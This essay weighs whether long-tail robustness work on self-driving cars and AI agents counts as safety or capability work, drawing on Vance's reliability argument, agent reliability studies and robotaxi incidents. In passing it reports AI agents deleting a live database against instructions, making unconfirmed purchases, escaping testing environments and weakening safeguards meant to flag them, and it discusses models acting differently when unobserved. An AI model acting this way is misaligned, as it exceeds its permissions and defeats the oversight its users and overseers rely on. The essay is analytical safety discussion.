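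The benchmarks are also becoming a worse guide to whether a safety project has made models more capable, because a test that models almost always pass can't reveal improvement. VentureBeat, citing researchers at Stanford, reported that agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

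### Will the market pay for the worst case?

Alyssa Vance's 2022 post *Humans are very reliable agents* tries to explain why AI was advancing quickly in language and images while self-driving cars seemed stuck. Researchers judged most models by their average performance, but a car has to match people in the worst case. The best models read about 99.9% of the digits correctly in MNIST, a standard handwriting test. The test had only 10,000 images, some of them ambiguous, so it could hardly measure higher accuracy than that.

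Vance assumes that human drivers make 100 decisions per mile and have one death per 100 million miles, which gives one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. Redwood Research, which was studying worst-case performance in language models, had reached 99.997%, between four and five nines.

Commenters objected that most of those 100 decisions are not matters of life and death, and that a driver can usually correct a bad one. This is a serious problem for the figure of ten nines, though Vance offers it only as a rough estimate. Being able to correct mistakes also helps explain why people drive so reliably. A driver who sees something strange ahead slows down, which leaves time to notice a mistake and fix it.

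Vance had also worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs. The team did not let its language model generate text, and people approved every spoken line in advance. Waymo similarly chose Chandler for its wide, dry streets. Both companies made the task easier because their systems were not yet reliable enough for the full one.

Vance concludes that companies will have to improve AI's worst-case behaviour to make money, which is good for safety, but that much of the danger from AI lies in a small number of very bad outcomes. The same engineering may therefore produce systems that are almost always safe but still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

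Cruise is a fairly good example of this on a small scale. Its good average record gave its leaders confidence until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But regulators could take the cars off the road, and Cruise could write a fix. Vance is worried about failures so large that nobody gets the chance to learn from them. The driving record provides little evidence about those, because a single car can do only limited damage.

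### Four ways to apply the label

People who disagree about whether long-tail robustness is safety work are often using different tests. They may ask what the work is for, whether it adds to general AI capability, whether it makes money, or whether companies would do it anyway. Some of the driving work gets a different label depending on the test.

| Work | Stated aim | Gain in general AI capability | Value to the company | Would it have happened without outside pressure? |
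|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber keeps an object's history when its label changes | Safety | None | High | Probably, but perhaps later |
| Tesla makes its attention warnings stricter | Safety | None | Probably negative | Probably not |
| Waymo stops its cars from passing school buses | Safety | None | Low, unless someone penalises the passes | Partly |
| Waymo builds simulated floods on a general world model | Preparing for rare scenes | Little | Potentially high | Yes |
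| Uber replaces two test operators with one | More test miles | None | Seemed high until the crash | Yes |

The stated aim of robustness work is the easiest criterion to check and probably the least informative. Uber's engineers said they turned off hard braking for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers, and they may well have meant it. Conversely, the check that finally stopped Cruise's car from dragging the pedestrian was meant for mechanical faults.

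Nearly all of this work counts as harmless under Hendrycks's test, which is based on the effect on general capability. That seems correct if the worry is about dangerous AI arriving sooner, since a car that stays stopped for a school bus does not help anyone build a more powerful language model. But Uber's removal of the second operator also passes, even though it made road testing more dangerous. Passing the test can therefore rule out one type of harm without showing that the work makes people safer.

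Commercial value is an unstable test of whether work counts as safety or capability, because it depends on what other people will punish. In December 2025 Waymo could fix its school-bus problem and keep its service running. If Texas had threatened to withdraw permission to operate, the same few software changes would have been worth a great deal of money, but it would be odd to say that the threat had turned safety work into capability work.

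The most useful question for a funder or researcher choosing a project is whether a company would have done the work anyway. This suggests leaving ordinary scene-handling to the companies and focusing more on warnings, disclosure and failures that affect a whole fleet at once. But someone has to guess what the company would have done, and companies have an incentive to seem less willing than they are if others might pay.

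Outsiders can still do good by speeding up robustness work that a company would eventually do anyway. Uber resolved the conflict between its radar and the Volvo's emergency braking within nine months of Elaine Herzberg's death. An outsider who had persuaded Uber to do so a year earlier might have saved her life, even though the company was capable of doing the work itself.

None of these tests changes whether the work makes people safer. Keeping an object's history would have helped protect Herzberg whether or not it also made the ride smoother.

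### Agents that sell before they are reliable

Robotaxi companies could not run a real service until their cars handled most of the tail, but companies already sell general-purpose models that fail often. VentureBeat reports scores of 62.9% to 70.2% for several of the top models of early 2026 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks such as changing a booking. A robotaxi that failed on close to three trips in ten would have no customers. Some of the models' failures may reflect errors in the test, since a later check found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

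Of the research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not be due entirely to better agents.

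The researchers still found the agents extremely useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Asked hypothetically in a survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. The agents need help more than half the time, but they can still be this valuable because the researchers are there to help, much as a Tesla owner is there to take over from the car.

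This weakens Christiano's point for general-purpose AI. Unreliability blocks many uses, but the remaining uses are already a very large business. A company can make a lot of money by improving what its agents can do while a person checks their work, and may put off work on the later nines of reliability for years.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between assisting people and replacing them. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate a coding assistant that is sometimes wrong, but when an agent issues refunds by itself, nobody is there to catch its mistakes. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the other 10% may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement.

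### Does reliability come with capability?

If more capable models automatically became more reliable, the labelling dispute would matter much less, because companies would produce reliability in the course of their other work. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability does improve with capability, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed the check for errors.

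Each model tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the software tools fail at random a fifth of the time. They measured consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well each model's stated confidence predicted success.

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how reliability can differ from accuracy. If p is the chance that an agent succeeds on a particular task, its consistency on that task is

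(2p − 1)²,

and the overall figure is the average across tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Then p is either 1 or 0, and its consistency is a perfect 1. Another agent has a 60% chance on every task, so its consistency is (0.2)², or 0.04. Both have 60% accuracy, but a company can give the consistent agent the tasks it is good at and keep it away from the others. (With only five attempts per task, luck would raise the other agent's measured score to about 0.23 on average.)

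Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models handled broken tools well but often did worse when a request was reworded, the reverse of what most people would expect. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

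The headline result makes safety look a little worse than it is. Two-ninths of the overall score depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which matters for audits and budgets but may not matter to a customer seeking a refund. The score also leaves out how often agents broke rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm this could do. Rabanser and colleagues report these violations separately because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Recent models did markedly better on this measure, though charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

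Part of the tail has been shrinking as models improve, including some of the most important behaviour. The researchers suspect that developers trained for this on purpose but can't confirm it from outside. Newer models have come out since, and two benchmarks cover only a little of what agents now do.

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is consistent, but reply that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tasks. Two models with equal accuracy can still differ greatly in how safely a company can use them.

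They also expect reliability testing to speed up the development of more capable models, because developers need to know where agents fail. They present this as a benefit, but by Hendrycks's test it is a capabilities externality. A general agent that learns to recover from a strange error message gets better at nearly every kind of task. Work on rare road situations mostly improves only driving, so the driving case probably understates how likely long-tail robustness work is to advance general AI.

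### One serious error in 10,000 tasks

Some agent failures become public quickly. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Others are much harder to spot than a car standing in a flood. If an agent puts a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, the customer may find it months later or never.

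Suppose a company's agents handle ten million tasks a day and make one serious error in every 10,000, or 1,000 serious errors a day. If five million customers each delegate two tasks a day, a typical customer will go almost 14 years between serious errors. Only about 7% of customers will have one in any given year, so nearly everyone's own experience will suggest that the agents are safe.

Another nine of reliability would prevent 900 serious errors a day, but for each customer it would only raise the average wait for a serious error from 14 years to 137. Few customers would pay much extra for this. A robotaxi operator has more reason to pay for later nines, because it sees every crash in its fleet and bears much of the cost. An AI company could in principle track errors across all its customers, but customers may not notice errors and so may not report them, and the losses often fall on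 the customers or on other people.

Greater reliability can also lead customers to stop checking, as it can with Tesla's drivers. Suppose human reviewers had been catching 90% of a system's errors, and customers dismissed the reviewers once the system made a tenth as many. Just as many errors would get through as before, and most of the benefit would be commercial, because the customers would save the reviewers' wages.

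AI agents are also harder to compare with people than self-driving cars are. Police records give a rough rate of crashes per mile for human drivers, but no one counts serious errors per office task. Vance tried to estimate how rarely McDonald's staff are racist to customers. He assumed that one case a year makes the news and that this is a tenth of the total, which gave a rate of one in 2.5 billion customers served. The true rate could be many times higher if much less than a tenth of cases make the news. Without a decent baseline, neither a company nor its critics can easily show whether its agents are safer than employees.

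American AI companies also generally don't need a permit to sell a general-purpose model, so regulators usually have no permit to withdraw. A serious incident can still hurt them. OpenAI linked the growth in its safety effort partly to the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and California sued OpenAI in November. But such pressure comes after a failure and is less predictable than a rule that a company must satisfy before launch.

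### Failures in what an agent tries to do

The cases in California's lawsuit are quite different from flooded roads. EconoTimes reported that the state was suing over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments. OpenAI had disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. Unlike a car that can't drive properly in a flood, an agent that weakens a safeguard may be able to leave it alone.

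A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* raised a similar problem with counting human errors. Guns look very safe if only accidents count, but most gun deaths are suicides or homicides. Vance replied that murder is like misalignment, in which a system has the wrong goals, rather than like error. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the impressive record of human reliability covers only one of the ways people cause harm.

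Making an agent complete tasks more reliably doesn't necessarily help if it has the wrong goals, and could make those goals more dangerous. An agent that is good at getting round obstacles may also be good at getting round a safeguard that blocks its task. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated but still pursue goals its user never intended.

Stephen Casper, who works on how to understand what happens inside AI models, has argued that the two problems overlap more than this suggests. Any misaligned model has something like a bug, in that some inputs will make it do bad things. Casper struggled to think of a tool that could find the most insidious of these bugs but not help find ordinary ones, such as those in self-driving cars. Casper therefore wanted safety researchers to work more closely with engineers on practical applications.

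Christiano disagreed, drawing on the research he was then leading at the Alignment Research Center, which focused mainly on two problems. An AI might answer questions by predicting what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows to be true. It might also recognise when people are testing it, and behave differently once it believes it is free to act. Christiano thought neither problem was likely to matter much for cars, because engineers can check what is on the road and a car is unlikely to understand the road in a way that people can't follow. He thought anyone who mainly wanted safer cars would do better to find out which failures matter most and work on those.

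Another participant in the discussion offered Casper a possible counterexample, a tool that detects whether a model is being truthful, perhaps by comparing its internal activity on contrasting statements. The participant suggested that improving this technique in general could also help with cars, while adapting it to truthfulness would help them less. Casper called the distinction useful. Christiano saw a more plausible overlap in adversarial testing and training, where researchers search for inputs that make a system fail.

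Christiano seems mostly right about the driving record. Investigators traced the failures at Uber and Cruise to discarded tracking data, a misjudged impact and a bad map, and Waymo traced its main school-bus fault to conflicting priorities. None of them found that a car able to drive safely had deliberately driven unsafely, and the only concealment in these cases was by people.

But newer driving models give Casper some support. When Wagner and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning, most described better actions than the ones they took. An engineer would want a tool that reveals what actually determined the car's path, and so would someone investigating why an AI agent disabled its own monitoring. As cars come to use the same general models as other products, more of these tools should work in both.

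Robustness also matters for safeguards. A program that monitors agents for dangerous behaviour has its own long tail, because the worst behaviour may look like nothing in its training data. False alarms are a problem too, as they were for Uber. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people start to ignore a detector that goes off too often. Making such a monitor reliable in rare cases is a much clearer example of safety work than making the agent better at unusual tasks.

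### One label or several

A single label is useful because it is simple. A student choosing a career or a donor with little time can't investigate every project, but can apply the rule that long-tail robustness is safety work. The rule also gives engineers at ordinary companies some credit for work that prevents harm. Calling all long-tail robustness work capability work would be a worse simplification, because it could drive safety-minded researchers away from problems that hurt people now.

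The trouble is that work on an agent's tail is as varied as work on a car's. Sorting it by what the engineers actually do gives something like this, although the entries are judgements and a particular project could easily be an exception:

| Work on an agent | Example | Likely gain in general capability | Would sellers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling unusual tasks | Recovering when a database changes format | Often substantial | Yes |
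| Recognising its limits | Asking for help when it is likely to fail | Some | Yes, until the questions annoy customers |
| Accepting less speed or convenience | Requiring confirmation before it deletes files | None | Reluctantly |
| Giving outsiders evidence | Publishing errors from repeated tests | Small and indirect | Mainly when the results look good or someone requires it |
| Controlling what it tries to do | Testing whether it behaves differently when unobserved | Varies | More readily after an incident |

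This is a better guide for spending money. Suppose outside researchers find a way to halve the 1,000 daily errors in the earlier example. Their work is labelled "robustness" whether or not the company would have found the method itself. If the company would have found it a year later, the researchers prevent about 180,000 errors. If the company would never have looked, they prevent that many every year for as long as people use the product.

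Hendrycks has already shown how such sorting might work for truthfulness, by dividing it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Hendrycks counts accuracy (having correct beliefs) as a capability, and calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what one believes) as safety. The agent study by Rabanser and colleagues suggests that this division is practical, since they could measure calibration separately from accuracy. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA the models got no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong.

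The main objection is Hendrycks's own worry about motivated reasoning. A company can more easily make its favourite project sound like safety when it has many categories to choose from than when it must meet one strict rule. For example, a laboratory that wants a more capable agent can describe the work as teaching the agent to recognise its limits, and that description may be partly true.

But a strict ban on capabilities externalities, applied to general-purpose agents, would exclude much work that prevents accidents, and companies would still do the profitable parts. Sorting by kind of work also doesn't require trusting researchers' descriptions, because a funder can ask in advance which failures a project should reduce, and by how much, and then check whether it did. NHTSA did something similar when it tested whether Tesla's recall had changed the car's warnings.
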